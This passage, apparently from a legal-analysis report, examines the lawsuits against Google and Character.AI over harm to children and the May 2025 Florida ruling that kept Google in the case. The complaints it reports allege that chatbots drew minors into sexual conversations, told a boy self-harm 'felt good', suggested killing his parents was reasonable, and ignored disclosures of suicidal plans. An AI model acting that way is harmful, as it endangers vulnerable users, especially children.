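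If that report is right, Google knew about the general danger before it made the deal, even if it did not know about Sewell. Because Google did not acquire Character.AI, any costs from that danger would fall first on the startup. Google therefore had much less financial reason than an ordinary buyer to check how the app affected children and to fix it.

Creditors can sometimes recover money that a company paid to its shareholders while it could not cover its debts, or when the payment left it with too little to operate. But they have to prove that the company was in that position at the time, and its failure two years later does not by itself make the payout improper.

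### What the founders did next

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, played a key part in bringing Shazeer back, according to International Business Times. Brin said at a conference that Google had been too timid about releasing AI applications, which was close to Shazeer's complaint when he left. Shazeer became a vice-president of engineering and one of the leaders of Gemini. De Freitas took a less prominent job as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, and still worked there in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

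Shazeer announced in June 2026 that he was leaving for OpenAI. He called the decision difficult and said he was proud of what he and his colleagues had built at Google, according to *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had wanted to work with Shazeer since the company began. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said Shazeer would lead its research on model architecture, the basic design of its AI models, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026).

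He stayed at Google for less than two years after the deal. Huxiu blamed Google's slow internal reviews for his departure. That would fit with why he left in 2021, but his public statement did not give a reason. He was working at OpenAI by the time Character Technologies went bankrupt (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

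## What the families alleged against Google, October 2024 to September 2025

Megan Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) was 93 pages long. About seven pages covered Google's role, and most of the rest covered the app and her son's use of it. Over the next eleven months, five more families sued, and their lawyers added substantially to the allegations about Google.

### Garcia's claims

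Garcia made most of her claims against all the defendants together. Those that covered Google were:

- strict product liability, both for a defective design and for failing to warn users and parents
- negligence per se, which treats breaking a protective law as carelessness in itself (here, laws against sexually abusing or soliciting minors)
- unjust enrichment
- breach of Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a consumer protection law
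- intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires outrageous conduct
- wrongful death and related claims for what her son's estate and family had lost

Her summary of the ordinary negligence claim mentioned only the startup's conduct.

She amended the complaint on 9 November 2024, partly for a procedural reason. Law360's *Mother Details Jurisdiction In Suit Alleging Character.AI Led To Son's Suicide* (2024) reports that the judge had asked about Google LLC's citizenship, because a federal court can hear a case like this only if the two sides are citizens of different states. The amended complaint also accused Google of aiding and abetting, or knowingly giving substantial help to the startup's wrongdoing, a claim that does not require Google to have made or sold anything.

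Google counted eight claims against it in Garcia's amended complaint. According to the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Google objected that five of them treated the defendants "as if they were one entity". The objection had some basis, because Garcia had alleged in a single sentence that Character.AI, its founders and Google all designed the app to manipulate children. Her lawyers replied that they had alleged specific facts about each defendant, and that the defendants had worked together.

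### The facts alleged about Google

Garcia alleged that Google made or supplied the technology, knew it was dangerous, helped the app to run and profited from it. The evidence for these allegations varied a lot.

She alleged that Google had contributed enough money, staff, intellectual property and AI technology to the making of the app to count as a "co-creator", and that it was instrumental in designing and marketing the app. She pleaded both allegations only on information and belief. In describing Google's role, she did not identify any employee Google had lent to the startup or any code it had handed over.

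In a sworn declaration from August 2025, which Garcia attached to her Senate testimony, Shazeer said the startup's model drew on research he had published at Google but contained no Google trade secrets, proprietary code or proprietary data. His denial goes further than the Google spokesperson's because it covers what the founders did. However, he was a defendant with a lot to lose, and no court tested his account at trial.

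Garcia had better evidence of what Google knew, including its refusal to release the founders' chatbot and the dispute over the *Stochastic Parrots* paper. She also alleged, without the "information and belief" qualification, that Google's internal research had reported for years that "the C.AI technology" was too dangerous to launch. But Google's researchers had studied Meena and LaMDA, and the two sides disagreed about whether Character.AI used the same technology.

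Google had announced the cloud partnership itself, so nobody disputed that it had helped the app to run, only how much that help mattered. Shazeer said in his declaration that the startup got the vast majority of its computing power from Microsoft and Oracle until March 2023, and that it chose Google that May after considering another provider. This is compatible with the startup's statement that it had used Google Cloud "from day one", because a company can run its databases with one provider and rent most of its chips from others. If he was right, the founders built and launched Character.AI mainly on other companies' computers, and Google's large role began around the time Sewell started using the app.

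Garcia alleged that Google had profited from the partnership through increased revenue and an edge over Microsoft, citing a television interview with Shazeer. She also pointed to the 2024 licence for models developed with users' data. On information and belief, she alleged that Google would build the startup's model into Gemini and might be planning its own companion chatbot.

### The shell allegation

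Garcia's most serious allegation combines these four into a single story. In 2021 the founders had a chatbot that Google thought too risky to release under its own name. They left and released one themselves, free of Google's safety rules, and millions of people, including children, tried it. Once the technology had proved valuable, Google paid $2.7 billion for a licence and took the founders back. This left "a shell of a company", which still faced the families' claims. Garcia believed that Google's 18 months of funding would only cover winding down the business.

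Google did refuse to release the chatbot, and the founders did want to launch quickly and later returned to Google. The parties dispute whether Google planned their departure and return. Garcia pleaded that part on information and belief, alleging that the defendants "agreed and/or understood" that the founders would have to leave to get around Google's policies. She used the same qualification for the allegation that Google was protecting its brand, but not for the "shell" remark, which described the 2024 deal and similar ones by Microsoft and Amazon.

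The Texas families, who had the same lawyers, alleged an agreement, which is much harder to prove than an understanding. They claimed in their complaint, again on information and belief, that the founders and Google had agreed to "temporarily sever their formal ties" so that the founders could develop the technology elsewhere and then supply it to Google.

Matthew Bergman, the founding attorney of the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented the families, said in *Google-Backed AI Startup Tested Dangerous Chatbots on Children, Lawsuit Alleges* that Google had "facilitated the creation of a shell company" and later "essentially bought it back". Garcia had said the startup was a shell after the 2024 deal, but Bergman was saying it had been one from the beginning. His claim is hard to accept because, by Shazeer's account, five investors put about $43 million into the startup within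 weeks of its founding, and it had about 150 employees by the time he left.

The families' own allegations are also hard to reconcile with a secret agreement. They alleged that Google's chief executive personally encouraged both men to stay, which would be odd if Google had agreed to their leaving. They also alleged that the startup had tried and failed to partner with other big technology companies. Shazeer swore that he did not consider returning to Google until about November 2023, and that he talked to Meta, OpenAI and xAI before deciding. His lawyers said that Google's safety policies had nothing to do with his departure.

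After taking Shazeer's testimony, the families' lawyers answered him in a September 2025 filing about whether the Florida court had jurisdiction over him. They wrote that he had created the startup to evade Google's safeguards and then sold the product back to Google. Many passages are blacked out in the public version, including one about a restriction in his employment contract with Google and another about something he did almost immediately after leaving. If the lawyers meant that he broke the contract, that would suggest he was acting against Google's wishes rather than carrying out a plan he had made with the company.

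The public evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the story, in which the founders left a cautious Google to launch a product it would not launch, and Google later paid to get them and their technology. Google could have benefited this way without anyone planning it in 2021.

### The Texas suit

Two Texas families sued on 9 December 2024, naming the same defendants as Garcia: Character.AI, its two founders, Google and Alphabet. The families identified themselves and their children only by initials.

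J.F., a boy with autism, was 15 when he began using the app in about April 2023. His mother alleged that he almost stopped talking and lost twenty pounds in a few months. A character told him that it had cut itself and that it "felt good for a moment", and he later cut his own arms. He punched, kicked and bit his mother when she took his phone away. In November 2023, his parents found the app and a chat suggesting that killing them might be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), his mother described what happened to him as online grooming and psychological abuse.

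The other child, B.R., was an 11-year-old girl. Her family alleged that the app had manipulated her and exposed her to sexual content.

The lawyers devoted about twice as many pages to Google as in Garcia's original complaint. They extended the ordinary negligence claim to all the defendants and listed aiding and abetting as a separate claim against Google. They cited Alphabet's quarterly report for the $2.7 billion price, a more reliable source than the press reports. They added $410 million for "intangible assets" to that price, though a company would normally record such assets as part of the price it paid.

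Their most important addition concerned what Google knew after the app came out. They alleged, on information and belief, that by spring 2023 Google had spent significant resources studying how people used Character.AI, and that it had actual knowledge of the foreseeable harms. If discovery had confirmed this, it would have mattered more than anything Google's researchers wrote about LaMDA, because it concerned the app itself, at just the time when Sewell and J.F. were starting to use it.

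The public sources the families cited were much weaker. One was a Futurism article about users getting the app to "talk dirty", published on 10 April 2023, four days before Sewell downloaded the app. It shows that anyone at Google following the startup could have known about the sexual chats. The other was an article in The Verge about teenagers and chatbots, published in May 2024, so it cannot show what Google knew a year earlier.

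The families also alleged outright that Google had "directed and controlled" the app's design. The only specific act they described in that passage was Google giving Character.AI an "Editor's Choice" badge in its Android app store. The badge is unlikely to have affected J.F., even if it misled other parents. His parents used Apple's controls to block apps rated above 12+, and he could download Character.AI because Apple's store rated it 12+.

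### The Colorado and New York suits

Three more families sued on 15 and 16 September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York. Their complaints again named Character.AI, its founders, Google and Alphabet as defendants, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025).

Juliana Peralta, of Thornton, Colorado, died by suicide on 8 November 2023, aged 13, almost four months before Sewell. Her parents sued nearly a year after Garcia did. They alleged that chatbots drew her into sexual conversations and isolated her from family and friends. They also alleged that she told the chatbots several times that she planned to take her own life, and that the defendants neither intervened nor pointed her to help.

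The other Colorado case concerned T.S., a 13-year-old girl who needed a smartphone for medical apps. Her parents checked every app she asked for and used Family Link, Google's parental control software. In August 2025 they found that she had been using Character.AI anyway and that its chatbots had held obscene conversations with her.

The New York family sued on behalf of a 15-year-old girl they called Nina. In December 2024 her mother read about Sewell's death and blocked the app. Nina then attempted suicide and left a note saying that the bots "made me feel loved". She survived and has stopped using the app.

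These suits focused more on Google's app store. The lawyers called the app's rating on Google Play fraudulent because it listed Character.AI as suitable for children as young as 13. Nina's mother believed the rating was 12. The families could make this claim without proving anything about LaMDA or a secret plan, since it concerned what Google showed parents in its own store.

Google could answer the claim by saying that it did not choose Character.AI's rating, since ratings on Google Play normally come from a questionnaire that the app's developer answers for an outside ratings body. But Google decides which apps stay in its store. A former employee said that Google warned the startup in early 2024 that it might remove Character.AI because the app could be unsafe for teenagers. If it did, Google would have trouble explaining why it kept showing parents the rating.

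Google offered the Character.AI app only by carrying it in its app store, although CBS News described Google and Alphabet as companies that "offer the app".

In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle these suits along with the Texas and Florida ones. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the settlement covered Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. Two of the five suits were in Colorado, and there was one each in Florida, New York and Texas. The suits involved six children, including two in the Texas suit, and two of the six had died.

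### When the children were harmed

The table compares the dates of each child's alleged harm with Google's two main business deals with the startup. The founders' research at Google ended in 2021, before both deals and all of the alleged harm.

| Child | Alleged harm | Cloud partnership, 10 May 2023 | The 2024 deal, 2 August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Peralta, 13, Colorado | Suicide, 8 November 2023 | Six months before her death | Nearly nine months after her death |
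| Sewell Setzer III, 14, Florida | Suicide, 28 February 2024 | Nine months before his death | Five months after his death |
| J.F., 15 when he began, Texas | Self-harm, weight loss and violence, from 2023 | Around the time his decline began | Nearly nine months after his parents found the app |
| B.R., 11 when her family sued, Texas | Manipulation and sexual content, before December 2024 | Order unclear | Order unclear |
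| Nina, 15 when her family sued, New York | Suicide attempt, December 2024 or later | At least a year and a half before the attempt | About four months or more before the attempt |
| T.S., 13, Colorado | Obscene chats and isolation, discovered August 2025 | Two years before the discovery | A year before the discovery |

The 2024 deal came too late to have caused either death or anything J.F.'s parents found in November 2023. According to Insurance Journal, Garcia's lawyers pointed instead to Google's alleged role in developing the product before the deal.

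The deal could still be useful as evidence. For unjust enrichment, it would not matter that Google benefited after Sewell died, as long as the benefit came partly from his data. The founders' return to Google would also be the last step in the plan the families described, if there was one. The return alone proves little, because people often go back to a former employer without having arranged it when they left. The price suggests that Google had looked closely at the startup by August 2024, but it does not show what Google knew while Sewell was alive.

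Google's deal with Character.AI came before Nina's suicide attempt and the discovery of T.S.'s chats. Eighteen months of funding from August 2024 would have lasted until about February 2026, so both events probably fell within that period. The families could argue that Google's money was keeping the app open when it hurt their children, although paying for a licence is not the same as running an app. When their lawyers announced the suits, they focused on the app store rating and did not mention the deal.

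### Google's reply

Google responded in much the same way throughout. When the Texas families sued, it stressed that it and Character.AI were separate companies, according to Michigan Public (2024). Its spokesperson, José Castañeda, said that user safety was a top concern and that Google took a "cautious and responsible approach" to AI products.

After the May 2025 ruling, a Google spokesperson said that Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate". The spokesperson also said that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. With the last phrase, the spokesperson denied that Google was a parts supplier, a role that could have made it liable.

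Google was right that it did not own Character.AI, but a separate company can still supply part of another company's product or knowingly help it do wrong. Google's statement also did not mention the cloud services, the convertible note or the app store, all dealings between the two separate companies.

### Why the families sued Google as well

Google could also afford to pay damages, and the families' lawyers came close to saying so. In both Garcia's complaint and the Texas one, they wrote that the startup, its founders and Google should bear the losses because only they had "the ability to spread the cost" among advertisers who benefited from the app. The mention of advertisers fits Google's business better than Character.AI's, which relied on subscriptions and investors' money.

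This is a standard argument for strict product liability. A large company can absorb the cost of an injury or pass it on in its prices, while a family has to bear all of it. The argument helps explain why the law makes manufacturers pay, but it does not show that Google was a manufacturer.

The families had good reason to doubt that the startup could pay. Garcia said she could not find a real physical address for it or any patents it owned. The Texas families put its expected 2024 revenue at $16.7 million, little more than half of what Garcia said the app cost to run each month. But Shazeer said he understood that the startup had enough money for "multiple years" after he left in August 2024.

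The lawyers also wanted to change how technology companies behave. The law centre says its purpose is to use product liability to make consumer safety central to their economic decisions. Bergman complained that Google had gained the benefits of the technology without the financial or moral responsibility for it. If a large company can leave the risk of an unsafe product with a startup that cannot pay, suing only the startup gives the large company little reason to be careful.

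Some of the reasons for suing Google had little to do with its wealth. The Texas families wanted a court to stop the defendants from using any technology developed through the harm to their children. Google had a licence to Character.AI's models, so an order against Character.AI alone might not have stopped Google from using them. Much of the evidence about what Google knew was in Google's files, and it is usually easier to get documents from a defendant than from a company outside the lawsuit.

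Relying on the founders' money was also risky because both men argued that the Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Garcia's lawyers conceded that the usual grounds for jurisdiction did not apply. If the founders had won that argument and Garcia had not sued Google, she would have been left with a claim against only the startup.

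## The May 2025 ruling that kept Google in the case

Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida signed her order on 20 May 2025, and the court filed it the next day. About six of its 49 pages deal specifically with Google's liability. In those pages she let Garcia pursue the theories that Google had supplied a part of Character.AI and that it had knowingly helped Character Technologies do wrong.

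Conway first addressed Google's argument that Garcia had lumped the defendants together in a "shotgun pleading", a complaint so vague that a defendant cannot tell what it is accused of doing. She said Garcia's complaint was "not a model of clarity" but found that it gave each defendant adequate notice. A plaintiff may group defendants if she means that all of them did what she describes.

Conway sometimes grouped the defendants together too. On negligence, she wrote that they had created a foreseeable risk "by releasing Character A.I. to the public" and that they could control it. Google had not released the app, and she did not explain how it could have controlled the risk. Her reasons for keeping Google in the case are much clearer in the pages about Google alone.

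### Google as the supplier of a part

Garcia argued that Google was a component-part manufacturer, like a firm that makes brakes for another company's cars. Google replied that she had not identified any proprietary Google component in the app, and that Google had not substantially participated in adding one.

Florida law offers two routes to this kind of liability, which Conway took from *Scheman-Gonzalez v. Saber Manufacturing*, a 2002 state appeal:

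- **A defective part.** The part itself was defective and caused the harm, as when a brake line leaks and the car hits someone.
- **A defective combination.** The supplier substantially participated in fitting the part into the product's design, this made the product defective, and the defect caused the harm. The brakes might work perfectly on a small car, but their maker helped to put them on a lorry.

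A firm that sells sound brakes and has no hand in where they go is not liable under either route.

Conway first addressed the weakest version of Garcia's claim. If Garcia meant only that the startup had used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public, then Google had not supplied a component, because copying a company's published work does not make that company a supplier. Conway cited *Levine v. Wyeth*, a 2010 ruling from the same district. The plaintiff in that case argued that drug companies had supplied a component to the makers of a generic drug because a generic maker had chosen to use a label identical to theirs. The court rejected that argument.

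But Garcia alleged more than copying. She said that the model was first built at Google, that the startup developed the app "on Google's architecture", and that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology. If Google provided its own technology, it did supply something. Conway accepted these allegations for the time being.

Garcia alleged that the startup needed the infrastructure Google provided through their cloud partnership to build and maintain its products, and that without Google's chips the app "wouldn't be a product". Conway called this a "considerable level of involvement" and held that it supported the theory that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into Character.AI.

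She contrasted this with *Bearint v. Johnson Controls*, a 2006 case about the seats in 1995 Saturn cars. Johnson Controls had designed the seats together with Saturn, but the court held that working closely with a customer was not enough to count as substantial participation, since most parts are designed to work inside a finished product.

Conway did not explain what Google had done that Johnson Controls, the seat maker in *Bearint*, had not. The most likely difference is how much the startup supposedly depended on Google. But a product can depend on a company that had no part in designing it, as a car depends on petrol from an oil company that did not help design the engine. Johnson Controls had at least worked on the design of the seats for the car in its case, so *Bearint* arguably helps Google.

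The reasoning also combines an alleged component, which was a model, with alleged participation that was mostly a supply of chips. The startup had put a model into its app by September 2022, eight months before the companies announced their partnership. Garcia could answer that the startup kept training and changing its models on Google's chips afterwards, so the work of fitting them into the app continued.

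Garcia argued that the defect was the model's human-like manner, which led Sewell to read too much into what the characters told him. Conway accepted that this could have made the app defective and caused his death. She used the language of the second route and did not say whether Garcia had also established the first.

Some commentators have treated the chips as the component. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* says the court held that Google could be liable as a component manufacturer because it had supplied cloud infrastructure. Matthew Bergman, one of Garcia's lawyers, told Law360 much the same on the day of the ruling. The summary in Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* is closer to what Conway wrote, because it treats the infrastructure as a sign that Google had helped to integrate its own models. On that reading, a cloud company does not supply a component just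 by renting out chips if none of its own technology is in the app.

### Google as an accomplice

Garcia's other theory, aiding and abetting, has three elements, which Conway took from *Lawrence v. Bank of America*:

1. Someone else committed a wrong. Here that was Character Technologies.
2. The defendant knew about the wrong.
3. The defendant gave substantial help in committing it.

Google argued that it had not known of any wrongdoing or substantially assisted it, and that investing in a company and selling it services did not count as helping it do wrong. It also argued that nobody could be liable for aiding and abetting in a strict product liability claim, because a manufacturer can be strictly liable without knowing that its product is defective.

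Conway rejected this last argument in a footnote. A manufacturer may be liable for a defect it never noticed, but someone who helps it may have known about the defect. For example, a wholesaler might see cracked rungs on a factory's ladders and ship them anyway, even though the factory never noticed the cracks.

The defendant must have actually known of the wrong. It is not enough that it should have known or recklessly failed to find out. Most of the cases Conway cited concern banks whose customers committed fraud. Courts have dismissed claims against banks that merely ignored "red flags", such as unusual transactions.

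A plaintiff can still prove knowledge indirectly. In *Perlman v. Wells Fargo*, a 2014 appeal about a Ponzi scheme, the plaintiff alleged that the bank's fraud investigator had looked into the fraudster's accounts and quickly concluded that something unusual was going on, and that an internal report contained numerous entries about those accounts. The appeals court held that these allegations could support an inference that the bank knew about the scheme.

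Conway thought Garcia's allegations were comparable. Garcia alleged that Google's internal reports had revealed that LaMDA was defective, and that several employees had researched the dangers of Google's AI models. Conway held that if this was true, it was plausible that Google actually knew the startup was distributing a defective product.

The comparison has a gap because the investigator in *Perlman* looked at the fraudster's accounts, while Google's researchers looked at Google's own model, LaMDA. Conway relied on Garcia's contention that Character.AI had built its product on LaMDA to connect the two. Both theories against Google therefore depended heavily on that disputed allegation.

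If the startup built a new model, as Shazeer later swore, then Google's reports were about a different product. They would still matter, because chatbots of similar design may well have similar dangers. But they would be stronger evidence that Google should have known about the dangers of the startup's product than that it actually knew.

The help must be a substantial factor in causing the wrong. To decide whether it was, courts often use six factors from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). In that case, a woman kept the books for her partner's burglary business. He killed a man during a burglary, and the court held her liable for the death although she had not been there.

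Applied to Garcia's allegations, the six factors are:

- the act that the defendant encouraged: offering the public a chatbot that was dangerous to children
- the amount of help: the computing power that the app allegedly needed to exist
- whether the defendant was present: nobody from Google took part in Sewell's chats, although its computers may have been running them
- its relationship with the wrongdoer: Google had employed the founders, lent money to their startup and sold it cloud services
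- its state of mind: this depends on the disputed inference about knowledge
- how long the help lasted: over nine months between the announcement of the partnership and Sewell's death, plus whatever services Google provided earlier

Conway listed all six but did not go through them one by one. She pointed to Garcia's allegations about the amount of help, how long it lasted and how close the two companies were.

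Google's best precedent was *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 Supreme Court case. The family of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the Islamic State use their platforms. The companies won because the Islamic State had uploaded its material like any other user, and the platforms' algorithms had recommended it to interested users as they would any other content.

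Conway distinguished *Taamneh* because Twitter's service was open to the general public and not customised for the wrongdoers. Google's cloud services were available only to "highly sophisticated parties", and Google had adapted them to the startup's needs.

This argument has some merit, because Twitter had hundreds of millions of users and could not have known most of them, while Google chose this startup as a partner and advertised the partnership. But large cloud customers, such as Anthropic, often get tailored services. The purpose of the tailoring also matters. Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its services to running a large chatbot, but Conway did not point to any allegation that Google had adapted them to attract children or get around safety measures.

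### Adding the allegations one at a time

If Garcia had added the allegations to her complaint one by one, and the judge had ruled after each, we could see which ones kept Google in the case.

| Allegation added | Could Google be liable as a parts supplier? | Could Google be liable as an accomplice? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Former Google engineers founded the startup and used research that Google had published. | No. Under *Levine*, use of published work does not make Google a supplier. | No. Google has not knowingly helped anyone do wrong. |
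| 2. The startup's model was first built at Google, which contributed its own technology. | Not yet. Google has supplied a part, but there is no defect. | No. There is still no wrong for Google to know about. |
| 3. The model's human-like manner made the app defective and led to Sewell's death. | Arguably yes, by the first route, if the model was already defective when Google supplied it. | No. The startup has now done wrong, but Google does not know. |
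| 4. Google sold the startup ordinary cloud services. | No change. | No. Routine services are not substantial help. |
| 5. Google tailored those services to the startup, which could not have run the app without them. | Yes, by the second route, according to Conway. | Not yet. Google has given substantial help but does not know of the wrong. |
| 6. Google's researchers had reported that LaMDA was dangerous. | No change. Strict liability does not require knowledge. | Yes, according to Conway. |
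| 7. In 2024 Google licensed the startup's models and rehired its founders. | No change. | No change. |

Without the second allegation, the parts claim would fail because Google would not have supplied a part. The accomplice claim would also be much weaker, since Google's warnings about LaMDA would no longer concern the model in the app. Without the fifth allegation, Google's help would look routine, and Garcia would have to rely on the first route for her parts claim.

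### Where the 2024 deal came in

The deal comes last in the table because Conway did not rely on it when analyzing Google as a parts supplier or accomplice. She described it in the background to the case, and it came up in two other places.

One question was whether a Florida court had power over the founders, neither of whom lived in the state. Garcia argued that the startup was their alter ego, a company they controlled so completely that its dealings in Florida counted as theirs. To support this, Conway cited the allegations that they had formed the startup to bypass Google's safety rules and then returned to Google, leaving a shell behind.

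Conway found only that such allegations "conceivably could support" the alter ego theory. Garcia had never used the phrase "alter ego" in her complaint, and the founders said they had not realised she was making the argument. Conway therefore refused to dismiss the founders for the time being and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on the point, after which they could seek dismissal again.

Garcia also claimed unjust enrichment, arguing that Google had benefited from Sewell's data because the 2024 licence gave it access to models trained on users' conversations. Conway rejected this argument because Florida law requires the benefit to pass directly from the plaintiff to the defendant. The claim survived only because Garcia also alleged that Google had access to the user data itself.

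### The app as a product and its output as speech

The defendants mainly argued that Character.AI was not a product and that the First Amendment protected its output. These arguments concerned the app in general and would have helped Google as well as the startup.

Courts generally agree that ideas and words are not products. Conway cited failed lawsuits over a video game and the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. But in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as a product. The plaintiff there alleged that the app's design had distracted a driver, who then hit him, so his claim was about how the app worked rather than any idea it expressed.

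Conway made the same distinction, ruling that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained that the app did not check ages, gave users no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content.

The defendants made an unusual free-speech argument, based on users' right to receive the characters' messages rather than the startup's own right to speak. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that this meant claiming protection for the chatbot's "speech" even if the chatbot was not legally speaking.

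Conway agreed that the startup could defend its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But the defendants also had to show that the chatbots' output was speech. They compared the characters to those in video games and to people on social media, but Conway wrote that they "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

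Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett. Barrett reasoned that a platform makes a choice about what to express when it writes an algorithm to remove posts supporting a particular view. She asked whether that would still be true if the owners told a language model to remove "hateful" posts and left it to decide which those were. Conway thought Character.AI looked more like the second case and said she was not prepared to call its output speech "at this stage".

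The judge left open whether chatbot outputs are speech, and the defendants could have raised the question again. Garcia's lawyers have since overstated the ruling. Tech Justice Law wrote that the judge had concluded that chatbot outputs lacked the human intent needed for speech.

Conway dismissed one claim entirely, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and did not allow Garcia to rewrite it. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and everything had happened through Sewell's devices. The conduct must also be directed at the plaintiff or take place in front of her, and Garcia had not been present for the conversations. Conway told the defendants to answer the remaining claims by 10 June.

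### Goldman's criticism and other readings

Eric Goldman, a law professor who specialises in internet law, called the order "an extremely dangerous ruling for the entire AI industry" in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on his blog. He worried that any company that let others build on its language model could now be strictly liable for any resulting harm. Model makers might respond by offering only their own apps, which would concentrate the industry even further. He said he did not know enough about product liability to say how new this part of the ruling was.

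The tests are narrower than that, because a supplier is liable only if its part was defective or it substantially participated in creating a defective combination, and in either case the defect must have caused the harm. But Goldman's worry has some merit when the part itself is defective, since the supplier can then be liable however careful it was. It can also be hard to say whether a general-purpose model is defective, because a warm, human manner might be useful in a language tutor but dangerous in a companion for a lonely 14-year-old.

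One way to limit a supplier's exposure is to ask which company's choices caused the harm. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) applies this question to AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot app built on another company's model. The app's developers blamed the model for its sexually explicit messages, but the court took the evidence to show that they had deliberately shaped the chatbot to produce them. The paper argues that clear definitions can help courts separate harm caused by a model's own tendencies from harm caused by how someone deploys it.

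Under that approach, the startup would be responsible for the lack of age checks and the ellipsis that imitated typing. Responsibility for the stutters and the claims to be human is harder to assign, because they could have come from the original model, the startup's further training or the instructions for a particular character. Conway did not have to resolve this on a motion to dismiss, but the answer could have decided whether Google was liable at trial.

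Goldman's other main objection to the Google ruling was that he thought it was a leap to infer from employees' concerns in 2021 that Google knew a later product was defective. Google might have believed that it or the startup had since dealt with the problem. The court could not consider evidence of that on a motion to dismiss, but Goldman said such evidence could change the result at summary judgment, when a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

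He was right about the leap, which was larger than he suggested. He said that in 2021 Google refused to launch the Character.AI model itself, but Google had refused to release LaMDA, and the startup did not yet exist. The rule that a judge must accept the plaintiff's allegations does not fully resolve his objection. Courts have dismissed claims at the same early stage because the alleged facts showed only that a bank should have known, not that it did.

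Garcia's side later tried to strengthen its case on this point with a September 2025 declaration by Timnit Gebru, which Garcia attached to her Senate testimony. In it, Gebru quoted a warning from the end of the *Stochastic Parrots* paper that "applications that aim to believably mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms". This describes Character.AI far better than the passage about misreading text that Garcia had quoted in her complaint, but it refers to a whole class of applications and was written before Character.AI existed.

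Goldman also thought the product ruling made no sense, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and he found it obvious that words strung together are speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls Conway's First Amendment analysis "cursory" on its case page for *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that there is no clear basis for separating product from speech when a chatbot's words are the harm, and that Conway sidestepped the problem.

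*Operational Agency* (2026) locates the fault in design, specifically the chatbots' human mannerisms and the lack of age checks, and treats the ruling as support for judging AI systems by how they operate. The ruling is weak support for that view because it decided only whether the case could continue.

Design is easier to separate from expression in some features than in others. A judge can decide whether an app should check its users' ages without reading any conversations, but a chatbot's human manner consists largely of the words it produces. This is a particular problem for the parts claim against Google, because age checks belong to the app and the defect Garcia attributed to Google's alleged part was the human manner.

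Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law saw the ruling differently, saying it indicated a path for claims against "tech titans who provide funds and digital infrastructure" for harmful products. Conway's reasoning supports claims over infrastructure, at least where the supplier tailors it and knows of the danger. It gives little support to claims over funding, since Conway did not rely on Google's convertible note to keep the company in the case.

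Bergman told Law360 that the court "did not pick winners or losers" and that the families had a long road ahead. The court had only considered whether Garcia's allegations, if true, would be enough to keep Google in the case. The Law360 article wrongly reported that the court had found "sufficient evidence" of Google's contribution to Character.AI.

### What Garcia still had to prove

At trial, Garcia would have had to show that her version of the facts was more likely true than not. She filed an amended complaint on 1 July 2025 with more detail about how Google had allegedly aided the startup, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025). The two sides had until 4 May 2026 to finish gathering evidence. She could have won against Google on either theory, but each had several weak points.

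For the parts claim, she first had to prove that the app contained something Google had supplied. She would have needed documents, code or witnesses to contradict Shazeer's sworn denial. She also had to trace the app's human-like manner to Google's part, or show that Google had done more to fit the part into the app than Johnson Controls had done with its car seats. Showing that Google had done more would have been harder if, as Shazeer swore, the startup got most of its early computing power elsewhere.

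For the accomplice claim, she had to prove that the startup had wronged Sewell and that Google knew about it while helping the startup. Her best leads were Google's alleged study of how people used the app and its reported warning to the startup in early 2024. Even if Google gave that warning before Sewell's death on 28 February, it may have had only a few weeks to act on what it knew.

Garcia also had to show that Google's help was a substantial factor in the harm. Google could have argued that the same app would have run on someone else's chips and that Sewell would have had the same conversations. Her best reply was probably the startup engineer's statement in Google's promotional video.

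Both theories required proof that the app's design, not the ideas its characters expressed, had caused Sewell's death. The defendants could also have renewed their free-speech defence with better arguments. Even if Garcia had overcome these obstacles, the jury might have had to decide how much of the blame was Google's. *Operational Agency* notes that comparative-fault rules let courts divide liability according to what each party contributed to the harm.

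## From the ruling to the January 2026 agreement to settle

Judge Conway's ruling let the case continue, so the defendants had no automatic right to appeal. In US federal courts, a party normally has to wait for a final judgment, which here might not have come until after a trial. Character Technologies and Google asked for permission to appeal without waiting.

### The attempt at an early appeal

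The federal statute 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b) allows an early appeal if the ruling involves a controlling question of law, there is real room for disagreement about it, and an immediate answer could end the case sooner. Both the trial judge and the appeals court must agree to the appeal. In *Memorandum Opinion*, Bibas (2023), a federal appeals judge, called such appeals "rarely appropriate" when he refused one in an unrelated warranty case.

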